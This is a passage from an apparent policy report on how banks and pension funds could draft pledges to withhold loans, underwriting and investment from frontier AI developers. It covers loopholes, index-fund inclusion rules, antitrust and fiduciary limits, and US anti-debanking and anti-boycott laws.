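Lenders can apply this test because they study the contracts behind a project before they lend. They also have a financial reason to apply it. Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* describes a paper in which Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su model how trouble at one AI company would reach others. A bank's loans may appear to be spread across many project companies even though a few customers supply the money to repay all of them. A bank that maps those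 payments to measure its own risk has already done most of the work the pledge requires.

However, the main payer can change during a loan. In August 2026, JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ arranged a $2.6 billion loan to a financing subsidiary of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three. A lender could check the customers at signing and find a frontier developer among them three years later. The loan agreement can require the borrower to report new main customers, and the lender can refuse to increase or extend the loan if one of them is a covered company.

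The promise must also bind every relevant company in the banking group, including its fund manager. HSBC's coal policy covers "all relevant HSBC entities, products and businesses, including asset management", but it says only that they "will seek to" support the phase-out, and it makes an exception for legal duties to clients. A drafter can copy the wording on entities and replace "will seek to" with a firmer commitment.

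### Existing loans, undrawn money and refinancing

Most pledges cover only new business, so what they cover depends on how they define "new". Royal Bank of Canada's coal policy excluded new clients but let the bank keep financing at least 30 coal companies already in its portfolio. The campaign group Reclaim Finance called this "the biggest loophole that can be found in a bank sector policy", according to RBC Revealed's *RBC policy on coal “one of the worst of the global banks”*. The same wording in an AI pledge would exempt Anthropic at every bank in its credit facility, because it is already a client. A pledge should therefore refer to new transactions rather than new clients.

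Undrawn facilities are harder, because the bank has already promised the money. Suppose a bank holds a tenth of Anthropic's $15 billion facility and pledges on 1 January 2027 to make no new loans. Anthropic can still borrow up to $1.5 billion from it until September 2031. Refusing would break the contract, so the pledge has to say the bank will honour requests under facilities it has already signed. It should also state the amount, or the public may be surprised if the bank's lending to Anthropic goes up after the pledge.

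The chip vehicle raises the same issue on a larger scale. Its lenders release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expected them to have released around $24 billion by summer 2027. Each payment is new money for chips, but the lenders agreed to all of them in 2026. It seems fairest to date a loan from the day the bank committed to it, provided that the bank publishes how much it has yet to pay out.

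A bank can't use that argument for anything that needs its new consent. When a credit facility nears its end, the company normally asks its lenders to extend it, and they may also agree to raise the limit or loosen the conditions. A pledge should treat an extension or increase as a new loan. It may allow minor amendments that neither add money nor give the borrower more time, such as a change in reporting dates.

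The clause should explicitly bar refinancing, which means replacing an old debt with a new one. Banks sometimes argue that refinancing adds nothing to what the company owes, but without it the company would have to repay the loan, so refusing to refinance puts some pressure on the company. The clause could make an exception for rescues, since a lender may recover more by rescheduling a failing company's debts than by demanding immediate payment, but the exception should exclude new money.

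Selling an existing loan to another lender takes it off the bank's books, but the developer keeps the cash and owes it to the new lender instead. A bank that wants to withhold capital achieves more by holding the loan and refusing to extend it.

Some oil policies define "new" by the project's age. Under its *Sustainability risk policies framework*, HSBC refuses finance for fields that got their government permits after 31 December 2021, but it can still make new loans for older fields. An equivalent date in an AI pledge might exempt data centres that the developer had already agreed to lease. That exemption would be very large, because as of June 2026 Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone also describe their first chip deal, for a little over one gigawatt of equipment, as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through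 2028. If a pledge exempted existing programmes, a bank could still finance the remaining 19 or so gigawatts.

### Advice, derivatives, leasing and onward lending

A bank can help a developer get money by advising it, without lending to it or selling its securities. HSBC's oil policy covers "new advisory services" as well as new finance, and Hyperion shows why a drafter might copy that. Morgan Stanley worked directly for Meta as its adviser, but the bonds it sold were the joint venture's.

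Merger advice can also help a developer get capital. The merger of SpaceX and xAI gave xAI, a frontier developer, access to SpaceX's money and, four months later, to the proceeds of SpaceX's share sale. A drafter can ban advice on any merger that would bring a covered company new capital or a richer parent, but a ban on all merger advice is easier to apply.

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In an interest-rate swap, a company that pays a variable rate on its loan exchanges that rate with a bank for a fixed one. The bank supplies no cash at the outset, but the swap makes the loan safer for the company to take on. Other derivatives pay the company a large sum at the start in return for later payments, so they are in effect loans. The pledge should cover those, along with swaps attached to any loan that the pledge would bar the bank from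 making. It can leave out ordinary currency trades.

Leasing belongs with lending. If a bank's leasing arm buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, Anthropic gets the chips without paying for them up front and repays the cost over time, as it would with a loan. A clause about loans and credit facilities might not cover leases. Custody, by contrast, is the safekeeping of investors' shares and bonds and supplies nothing to the company that issued them.

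The largest gap is probably onward lending. A bank may refuse to lend to Anthropic's chip vehicle but lend instead to a private credit fund that finances it. BIS notes that banks already support AI vehicles with funding lines. In coal, BankTrack's *End Coal Finance* campaign criticised the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, over its $300 million stake in Postal Savings Bank of China. Between 2019 and 2021, the Chinese bank underwrote $10.3 billion of coal companies' shares and bonds and lent them another $166 million.

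That example shows a connection between the IFC and coal, but not how much of the IFC's money reached coal, because Postal Savings Bank had other funds to draw on. The same problem weakens the obvious remedy of restricting how a loan is used. A bank can make a private credit fund promise not to spend the bank's loan on frontier developers, but the fund can comply by using that loan for other borrowers and its other money for chips.

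Apollo and Blackstone finance companies of every kind, so a bank that refused to lend to them at all would lose some of its biggest clients. A workable compromise is to judge each fund separately and refuse any that has put, or plans to put, more than 10% of its assets into covered borrowers. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but it would exclude a fund set up to buy AI debt while still allowing loans to a general one.

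### Conditions, the body that judges them and the end date

A pledge's exceptions often determine its reach as much as the ban does. When HSBC stopped financing new coal plants in 2018, it kept what it called "a targeted and time-limited exception" for Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam (Common Dreams, *HSBC divests new coal projects everywhere except Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam*, 2018). French banks went further and financed some coal companies case by case, relying on confidential information about when the companies would leave coal, so nobody outside the banks could tell whether those companies deserved the exception.

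A numerical condition can be almost as loose if the bank does the measuring. Barclays promised to stop financing companies that made more than half their revenue from coal-fired power. In 2023 it took part in two $400 million loans for Monongahela Power, an American utility that gets 95% of its electricity from coal. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Barclays’ $2bn coal loans expose ‘enormous loophole’ in its climate policy* (2024), Barclays denied that there was a loophole. It said that the limit applied only to revenue from generating power, and that the journalists had ignored the company's revenue from transmission and distribution. The loans may well have complied with the policy, but few people reading it would have guessed that such a utility could qualify.

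In an AI pledge, a bank might promise to withhold money "until frontier developers can show that their models are safe". Developers and their critics would disagree about whether that condition had been met, and the bank would decide. A usable condition refers to an event that outsiders can observe, such as the publication of an independent audit of stated risks, carried out by a firm that the developer does not own or choose.

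The pledge should then name who decides whether the condition holds. A bank's own committee would know the client well, but Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each earned about $113 million from Anthropic's share sale, and fees of that size would put pressure on the committee. A government finding carries more authority, but a regulator may never make one. A small outside panel that publishes its reasons would probably be best, and the bank could be stricter than the panel but not more lenient. The ban should continue if the panel reaches no decision or ceases to exist.

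GlobalCapital proposes dropping such conditions altogether. Each bank would instead publish how much finance it provided the previous year to clients in a harmful business, then reduce that amount at a stated pace. This works for coal companies, which borrow every year, but it would work badly for AI developers, which raise money in rare, very large deals. Goldman underwrote $16.7 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, so its total for 2027 could fall steeply even if it refused no one.

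An end date can usefully force a review, but it weakens a pledge if developers can wait for it to pass. Anthropic raised $107 billion in November 2026 and could comfortably wait out a one-year ban. Developers have less reason to wait if the term is longer, or if it renews automatically unless the bank publishes a decision to stop. A pledge with no end date is not necessarily stronger, because a bank can still abandon it, as JPMorgan and Goldman did with their coal and Arctic exclusions. A bank can also promise a year's notice before it withdraws or weakens its pledge.

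### New shares and traded shares

For a pension fund, the most important distinction is whether it buys shares from the developer or from another investor. Swedbank's Estonian pension funds got about €6.26 million of Anthropic shares in the IPO through a Swedish asset manager, according to Äripäev's *Swedbanki pensionifondid said Anthropicu aktsiaid 6,26 miljoni euro eest* (2026). Anthropic sold nearly all the shares in the offering, so about €6.1 million of that went to the company, before fees. If the funds had bought the same shares a day later, all the money would have gone to other investors.

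They would also have paid more, since the shares closed their first day at around $97, above the $83 offer price. That rise gave the funds a paper gain of roughly €1 million. A fund that refuses new issues but buys later misses the gain if the price rises in the meantime and avoids the loss if it falls.

When a fund sells shares it already owns, another investor buys them and the developer's cash stays the same. If enough investors sell, though, the price falls, and the developer has to give up more shares the next time it raises money or buys another company. A fund that wants to withhold capital should start with the purchases that give the developer money, such as private placements, venture rounds, new bonds and IPOs. It can then decide separately whether to stop buying traded shares and whether to sell the ones it has.

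### How a new listing enters an index fund

Index funds must buy a company's shares once it joins their index, and in 2026 FTSE Russell and Nasdaq changed their rules so that very large companies could join their indexes sooner. New York City's pension funds track FTSE Russell's Russell 3000. That index combines the Russell 1000, for larger companies, and the Russell 2000, for smaller ones, so a developer that joins the Russell 1000 also joins the Russell 3000. The Nasdaq-100 covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and products with more than $800 billion in assets follow it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026).

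The Russell rules below come from FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026), and the Nasdaq-100 rules come from Nasdaq's index methodology (2026). "Free float" means the shares the public can trade, excluding shares that founders and other insiders must hold.

| Fast-entry rule | Russell US indexes | Nasdaq-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Shares sold in the IPO must be worth more than the whole of the 500th-largest company ($17.5 billion in an estimate from May 2026) | Whole company must rank among the 40 largest members |
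| Day of measurement | First trading day | Seventh trading day |
| Usual date of entry | After the fifth trading day | After the fifteenth trading day |
| Minimum free float | 5%, within 12 months of entry | None |
| Minimum public voting rights | 5%, within 12 months of entry | None |
| Type of offering | Fully underwritten IPOs only | No underwriting rule |

Nasdaq previously required at least three full calendar months of trading and a free float of at least 10%, according to MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?* (2026). FTSE Russell, which used to make new companies wait for a quarterly review, noted that no IPO in the previous five years would have been large enough for its new fast route.

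Anthropic's case shows how mechanical the process is. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so its seventh trading day was 30 November, the same day Nasdaq ranked companies for its yearly revision of the index. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that Nasdaq announced the result after the tenth trading day, 3 December, and that Anthropic will join on 21 December along with the other changes. If it had listed one day later, it would have missed the ranking date and joined at least five trading days after that.

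Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 11 December as the likely date for Anthropic to join the Russell 1000. That is later than the five-day rule suggests, probably because FTSE Russell delays adding companies that list close to one of its twice-yearly revisions.

A pension fund could therefore refuse to buy Anthropic's shares in November and still own them through an index fund by Christmas. Anthropic receives no money when index funds buy its shares, but these purchases may make an IPO easier to sell, because the first buyers know that the funds will soon need the shares. The Russell rule about underwriting strengthens that link, because if no bank guaranteed the sale, the company would have to wait for the next quarterly review to join the index.

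The amounts start small in a broad index. FTSE Russell estimated that SpaceX would make up 0.11% of the Russell 1000, because the index counts only the free float. In the Nasdaq-100, which has far fewer companies and counts up to three times the free float, SpaceX had a weight of 2.9% by 10 November. A pension fund with $1 billion in each index would hold about $1.1 million of SpaceX through the Russell 1000 and $29 million through the Nasdaq-100. The Russell weight will tend to rise as insiders become free to sell and the index counts more shares.

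### Outside managers, custom indices and venture funds

A pension fund can leave a developer out of its index holdings, as AkademikerPension did with SpaceX, but not if it holds them through a pooled fund, where many investors own one portfolio and no single investor can remove a company. A large pension fund can instead have a manager run a separate account that follows the index except for companies on an exclusion list. It can also pay an index provider to calculate a custom version without those companies, so that the manager's results are compared with a portfolio the manager is allowed to hold. MoneySense mentions a similar service for smaller investors, direct indexing, in which the investor owns the individual shares and can drop any of them.

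The financial risk of dropping one company depends on its weight in the index. If SpaceX's price doubled while it made up 0.11% of the Russell 1000, a fund without it would trail the index by about 0.11 percentage points. At 2.9% of the Nasdaq-100, the gap would be about 2.9 points. Some large funds already depart much further from an index. The British People's Pension keeps about 49% of its main global share portfolio in American companies, against about 64% in a leading world index, according to Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*. Like the Australian and Canadian funds in the same article, it is concerned about depending on a few technology companies. Lider adds that funds that diversified this way have tended to lag behind the market.

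Managers who choose shares themselves need instructions too. Swedbank's funds bought into Anthropic's IPO through an outside firm. An outside firm could do the same for a pension fund that had pledged to stay out, unless the fund's contract with the firm prohibited it. The pledge should commit the fund to changing those contracts by a stated date.

Venture funds leave investors the least room to withhold capital from a particular developer. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest American public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic's listing. A pension fund can negotiate an excuse right, which lets it opt out of a particular investment while staying in the venture fund. It normally has to obtain this right before joining, and can't use it to undo an investment the venture fund has already made. The manager may also ask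 the other investors to make up the difference, in which case the developer gets just as much money.

A pension fund without an excuse right can sell its stake in the venture fund, often at a discount, or decline to join the manager's next fund. After a company's IPO, venture funds often give their investors shares instead of selling them and paying out cash. A pension fund that had never bought Anthropic shares could receive some this way, so it should state in its pledge how soon it will sell them.

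### Checklist for a pledge

The last column is a starting point for drafting. "Covered company" means a developer that meets the pledge's definition.

| Clause | Weak wording | What remains allowed | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | A fixed list of names | Finance for new developers and new parents | Any company over a computing threshold, and its parents, with a list updated yearly |
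| Activities | "Will not lend" | Selling shares and bonds | "Will not lend to, or arrange, underwrite or distribute new securities for" |
| Purpose | "To train frontier models" | General corporate loans and bonds | "For any purpose" |
| Related borrowers | "And its subsidiaries" | Hyperion and Anthropic's chip vehicle | "And any borrower that expects over half its income from covered companies, directly or through a tenant" |
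| The bank's own group | "The bank" | Deals by a sister company | "Every company in the group", with any exception for client funds stated |
| Existing contracts | "No new clients" | All further business with current clients | "No new commitments"; publish undrawn amounts |
| Renewal | Nothing stated | Extending or replacing old loans indefinitely | "No extension, increase or refinancing" |
| Other services | Nothing stated | Chip leases, merger advice, derivatives that act as loans | Name each service and say whether the pledge covers it |
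| Onward lending | Nothing stated | Loans to a fund that finances developers | Refuse funds with over a tenth of their assets in covered borrowers |
| Conditions | "Until models are safe" | Resuming whenever the bank chooses | An observable event, judged by a named outside panel; the ban continues until it decides |
| End date | One year, or nothing stated | Waiting out the ban, or quiet withdrawal | Several years, automatic renewal and a year's public notice of any change |
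| New securities | "Will not buy shares in the IPO" | Venture rounds, private placements and new bonds | "Will not buy any new security from a covered company" |
| Traded shares | "Will divest" | Selling at any time, or buying back later | A date for selling and a ban on later purchases |
| Index holdings | "Actively managed funds only" | Automatic purchase when the company joins an index | Separate accounts or custom indices, with a date for leaving pooled funds |
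| Outside managers | "Direct holdings only" | Purchases by managers and venture funds | Exclusions in every new contract, excuse rights, and a deadline for selling shares received |

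## Legal limits and political pressure on pledges

An institution that refuses on its own to finance an AI developer is usually within its rights. It faces much more legal risk if it coordinates the refusal with competitors or if it is investing savers' money. Officials also penalise American banks for turning away lawful customers. European law gives institutions more freedom to refuse.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

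The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, advises that any company may refuse on its own to do business with another. But an agreement among competitors to refuse may be an illegal boycott, especially if the group has market power.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, "per se", without studying their effects. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", examining whether the agreement harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or cutting output. The law firm Bona Law writes that courts typically treat boycotts agreed among competitors as per se violations, with limited exceptions.

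Banks compete to lend to Anthropic and to sell its shares. If its 22 underwriters had agreed to turn it down, that would have been an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer. Four of them handled most of the offering, so they would have had trouble denying their market power.

The banks could argue that the per se rule is meant for boycotts that hurt a rival, and that they gain nothing by sending a client away. That might get them judged under the rule of reason, but a bank that gives up AI fees has a commercial interest in seeing its rivals give them up too. Mondaq's *Antitrust Group Boycotts* describes a similar case, in which companies adopt costly social policies and then act together against a cheaper competitor, and predicts that the companies would be liable.

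Investors who jointly refuse to fund an AI developer are unlikely to defeat an antitrust claim by arguing that they acted to protect public safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, which argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

### The states' coal suit

In the leading American case on investors acting together, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds, in November 2024. Two more states joined later. The states accused the three managers of using their shares in coal companies to cut production, and said this raised coal prices and the managers' profits. Together, the three held about 25% to 34% of each of seven coal producers and smaller stakes in two more.

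In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the case go ahead. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) is useful to anyone drafting a joint pledge because it explains how a court can infer an unwritten agreement.

The states had no direct evidence of an agreement among the managers. Their best candidate was the managers' membership of climate groups such as the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, but Kernodle held that signing up is a commitment to the public and not necessarily to the other members. Similar behaviour isn't enough to prove an agreement either. A plaintiff also needs "plus factors", circumstances that make independent decisions less likely.

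Kernodle found enough of them, though he called it "a close call". BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the initiative on the same day, and State Street a few weeks later. All three had a financial motive, since their coal shares gained when coal prices rose, and a moral one, to fight climate change. Kernodle wrote that "even well-intentioned moral motives are no excuse for antitrust violations". The three firms had also allegedly pressed the coal companies to disclose future output.

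The judge declined to apply the per se rule because the alleged agreement was among investors to influence companies in another industry, and no court had dealt with such an agreement before. An agreement among banks to refuse a client would look more like an ordinary boycott, so the banks might be in a weaker legal position than the fund managers.

The ruling did not establish that the managers broke the law, because at that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The states alleged that the companies' output fell by 18% to 19% between 2019 and 2022 while prices rose by 21% to 25%. The managers replied that coal had been declining for decades and that 2019 was the wrong starting year. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) stresses that Kernodle had not yet taken up the economic questions.

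The states also relied on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans buying or using shares in a way that may substantially reduce competition. It exempts people who buy shares solely as an investment and don't use them to substantially reduce competition. Kernodle held that voting and private meetings can count as using shares.

The states' allegations about coal matter for AI because many investors would rather keep their shares and press developers to change. If managers with large stakes in Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic agreed to press all three to train fewer or smaller models, they would be doing something close to what the states allege. A fund that owns no shares in a developer cannot break Section 7 by using them, so on this point refusing to invest is legally safer than investing and campaigning with others.

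Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law, paid $29.5 million and accepted limits on its American funds for five years, as the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* sets out. It agreed not to join organisations that require members to make climate commitments, and not to sell a company's shares, or threaten to, as an "inducement of specific action or nonaction". The clause on selling shares isn't limited to climate, so Vanguard apparently could not promise, for example, to sell the shares of any AI developer that refuses an outside audit.

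BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the coal suit brought by state attorneys general. They argued that the chain from their investments to household electricity prices ran through "multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (Jarvis, 2026) reported on 2 November that the judge had narrowed the suit but kept the claims that Iowa and Nebraska had brought for their electricity consumers.

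The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has separately warned large shareholders. An investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form if it doesn't seek to influence control, and must otherwise file a much more detailed one. In October 2026 the SEC decided not to charge the three managers over a 2021 campaign to replace directors at ExxonMobil. But *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC warned investors they could lose the right to use the short form if they join a group formed to replace a company's directors. This rule doesn't affect a fund that simply declines to buy shares.

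### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks had their own climate group, the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021. Its members promised to bring emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), but began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. American banks left first, then Canadian ones.

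Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance broke competition law. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that the remaining members voted to close the alliance, which ceased operations on 3 October 2025. Its guidance for banks stayed available. Later that month, the net-zero initiative for asset managers, which had suspended its work in January after BlackRock left, stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025)).

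The threat of lawsuits and a hostile government were apparently enough to make banks leave the banking alliance, even though no court had ruled against it. Some banks may also have wanted a reason to leave. An AI alliance with formal membership would be an obvious target for the same opponents.

Several banks can still lawfully make similar pledges. A campaign group can publish a model text, and each bank can decide independently whether to adopt it, recording its own reasons and telling no competitor its plans. The riskiest clause would be one that brings the pledge into force once, say, ten banks have signed. Such a clause is attractive because no bank loses business alone, but it creates an agreement by making each bank's refusal depend on the others'. Banks may, however, lobby together for a law that bans the financing, because American courts protect joint petitions to government.

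### Duties to savers

Courts give a bank's directors wide discretion over which customers to take, but the law holds pension trustees to a stricter standard because they invest other people's money. For private employers' plans in the United States, a statute called ERISA imposes two main duties. Under the duty of loyalty, trustees must act solely in the interest of the plan's members and for the purpose of paying their benefits. Under the duty of prudence, they must use the care and skill of a knowledgeable person in the same position.

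*Spence v. American Airlines* tested both. A pilot sued on behalf of members of the airline's retirement plans. BlackRock managed index funds for the plans, and the pilot objected to how it voted the shares and pressed companies on environmental and social questions. The plaintiffs said this harmed members by seeking "socio-political outcomes rather than exclusively financial returns", as quoted in Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026).

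In January 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting BlackRock pursue non-financial aims in managing the company's retirement plans. He also found that American had met its duty of prudence, because its oversight of BlackRock followed normal industry practice. In September he awarded no damages, since the plaintiffs had not proved that the plans lost money. According to Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025), he issued a permanent order to keep non-financial aims out of the plans' management and voting. In February 2026 he rejected American's request to change the order.

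The decision came from one trial judge and does not bind other courts. It also concerned how a manager used shares it held, not whether a plan may refuse to buy them. But O'Connor found a breach without any proven loss, so a trustee cannot safely defend excluding an investment on moral grounds by saying it costs members almost nothing.

Two Danish funds refused to invest in SpaceX for reasons that American law would probably treat differently. AkademikerPension objected partly to the price. An American trustee who concluded through proper analysis that the shares were overpriced could refuse them, and might breach the duty of prudence by buying them. Pædagogernes Pension refused because it does not invest in weapons. A trustee under ERISA who refused for that reason, regardless of the expected return, would probably breach the duty of loyalty.

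A refusal based on catastrophic risk is harder to classify. The concern is financial in a sense, because an AI catastrophe would destroy members' savings along with much else. But the trustee would have to explain how refusing to invest makes the catastrophe less likely. Anthropic's offering had far more willing buyers than shares, so one fund's absence would have changed nothing. The argument is stronger if many funds refuse together, but they would then have to consider competition law.

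A trustee can rely more safely on risks to the company itself, such as lawsuits after an accident, a founder nobody can remove, or a price that assumes many years of fast growth. The trustee must believe these reasons. If the minutes show that the board decided on moral grounds and looked for financial reasons afterwards, the financial analysis will not help much.

State law, rather than ERISA, governs public pension funds such as New York City's and CalPERS. It usually imposes similar duties, but some states are stricter. Florida, for example, has required its public funds since 2023 to invest on financial grounds alone. A foundation with its own endowment has more freedom to decline an investment, particularly one that would conflict with its charitable purpose.

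### The federal order on fair banking

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what it calls politicized or unlawful debanking. According to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026), the definition covers any financial company that restricts loans or other services because of a customer's beliefs, or because of lawful business that the company "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons".

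The order and the main rule made under it are both addressed to regulators. In April 2026 two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), barred their own staff from criticising banks over "reputation risk", the risk that a customer makes a bank look bad. The rule took effect on 9 June. The FDIC (2026) notes that the rule places no obligations on banks. The Federal Reserve had proposed its own rule in February.

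The rule therefore doesn't forbid an AI pledge, but a bank can no longer use the common justification that its regulator might fault it for keeping a controversial client.

The pressure on banks comes more from the OCC's review of the nine largest national banks, which include JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citibank. In *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Releases Preliminary Findings* (2025), the OCC criticised all nine for restricting lawful industries, including coal, oil exploration, firearms, private prisons and tobacco. At least one bank had said that certain activities, "while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values", which is also the basis for many pledges.

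The OCC released its final report on 14 October 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*, Comptroller Jonathan Gould said banks need not serve every customer but should judge customers by objective, risk-based criteria. The OCC did not declare the old policies illegal. It will take a bank's record on debanking into account when the bank applies for certain approvals, and it is considering further rules.

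AI development is not among the industries the OCC listed. If a bank announced that it would not lend to frontier developers because their work is dangerous, the OCC would probably object on the same grounds as it did to coal policies. Declining a particular loan to Anthropic because of its heavy lease commitments would be much easier to defend.

The OCC supervises national banks, but a separate securities company in the same group normally underwrites shares. The OCC therefore has more direct power over a promise not to lend than over a promise not to underwrite, although the order's definition is broad enough to cover both.

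Florida, Tennessee and Idaho have passed "fair access" laws that regulate banks directly. Mondaq's *Federal And State Efforts Intensify Focus On 'Debanking'* describes these laws as generally banning banks from refusing service based solely on political opinions, religion or environmental and social standards. Florida's law also bans refusals based on a customer's business sector, unless the bank uses a quantitative, impartial measure of risk. A bank that refused to serve any frontier developer could break Florida's law even if no federal rule forbade the refusal.

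### Texas's laws on energy and firearms

In 2021 Texas passed two laws that use public money to punish banks for excluding certain industries. Senate Bill 13 protects fossil-fuel companies, and Senate Bill 19 protects the firearms industry.

Under SB 13, the state keeps a list of financial companies that "boycott" energy companies. Fenwick's *Strike Two* explains that state funds generally had to sell their shares in a listed company that did not stop boycotting within 90 days. Businesses with ten or more employees also had to certify that they did not boycott energy companies to win public contracts worth over $100,000. A boycott includes refusing to deal with an energy company, or limiting commercial relations with it, without an "ordinary business purpose".

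The American Sustainable Business Council, which expelled Barclays over the Alabama prison bonds, challenged SB 13 in 2024. A federal district court struck the law down in February 2026, holding that it violated constitutional protections of free speech and due process. The judge doubted that the exception had a clear meaning. Jones Day's *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Antiboycott Statute Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the judge as finding it "difficult to imagine" a boycott that was neither ordinary business nor protected expression.

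Texas appealed, and on 29 May 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit suspended the ruling until it decides the case. SB 13 is therefore enforceable for now, and the Texas attorney general's office indicated on 3 June that it would resume enforcement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Fifth Circuit Grants Stay of Injunction Blocking the Anti-ESG Boycott Law*. In *American Sustainable v. Hegar* (2026), Judge James Ho wrote that SB 13 "is about spending, not speech", and that officials may "boycott those who boycott others". He wrote only for himself, and the court's order gave no reasons. The lawsuit does not challenge SB 19.

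Neither law protects AI developers, but a broad AI pledge could fall under SB 13 by accident. Developers are building gas-fired power plants in Texas to supply data centres. A pledge that covers any borrower earning most of its income from a frontier developer might cover the owner of such a plant, and Texas could call that owner an energy company. A drafter can avoid this by leaving power producers out of the clause.

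Texas could also pass a similar law for AI. BlackRock was once on the state's list, but Bernd (2026) reports in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* that the firm has regained the favour of Texas's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and gas plants. When Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, announced the Vanguard settlement, he called it "especially great news" because AI was raising demand for energy (Nebraska Attorney General, *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard*, 2026). Officials who opposed coal exclusions may well oppose the exclusion of AI developers too.

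### What the Texas laws cost public borrowers

After the laws took effect in September 2021, five of the largest underwriters of municipal bonds left Texas. Cities, school districts and other public bodies sell these bonds to pay for buildings, roads and water systems. The five underwriters had handled about 35% of the debt in that market, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here’s What It Cost*.

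Garrett and Ivanov (2023), in *Gas Guns and Governments*, measured the cost of the five banks' departures by comparing public bodies that had relied heavily on those banks with others that had hardly used them. Borrowing costs rose more for the first group, by an average of 0.41 percentage points, as Quartz's *Texas’ anti-ESG stance is costing municipalities millions* reports. The departures were a likely cause, because both groups faced the same laws and the same bond market. Fewer banks were bidding, and more borrowers negotiated with a single bank instead of holding an auction.

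Garrett and Ivanov estimated that Texas borrowers would pay $300 million to $500 million in extra interest on the $31.8 billion they raised in the first eight months. A rough check gives a similar answer. If 35% of the debt cost 0.41 percentage points more, the extra interest would be about $46 million a year, which would add up to the estimated range over roughly seven to eleven years, a plausible life for such bonds.

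The estimate cannot separate the effect of the firearms law from that of the energy law, because both took effect at once. It also covers only eight months, and other banks may have moved in later and brought costs down. It is still good evidence that the public bears part of the cost when a state shuts out banks. The banks also lost business, with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citigroup among those whose share of the municipal market fell, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Red State Republicans’ War on ESG Will Have Losses on Both Sides* (2022).

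### Citigroup's firearms policy

Citigroup announced a policy in March 2018 on gun sales by its business clients and by shops that issued credit cards with the bank, five weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. These retailers could still sell guns, but only to buyers who had passed a background check. They also had to place restrictions on sales to anyone under 21 and stop selling high-capacity magazines and bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster.

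In January 2023 the Texas attorney general's office decided that Citigroup's policy discriminated against the firearms industry under SB 19. The decision shut Citigroup out of most public bond sales in the state. Citigroup kept the policy, and at the end of that year it announced that it was closing its entire municipal bond business.

The bank dropped its gun policy in June 2025, two months before the executive order, and said it would add political affiliation to its rules against discrimination. By then it had no municipal bond business in Texas to win back, so federal pressure seems a better explanation than the state law. The policy had lasted seven years and had never been illegal under federal law. It was also moderate, since a gun shop could satisfy the bank by changing a few sales practices, but the bank still dropped it.

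### European law and cluster munitions

European institutions have more freedom to withhold capital. EU law gives consumers a right to a basic payment account but gives companies no right to a loan. The EU's pensions directive requires member states to let funds consider the long-term environmental and social effects of their investments, as far as prudence allows. In Britain, the Law Commission concluded in 2014 that trustees may act on a moral concern if they have good reason to think members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial harm. Pædagogernes Pension's refusal to invest in SpaceX could pass a test like that, though an American trustee would struggle to defend the same decision.

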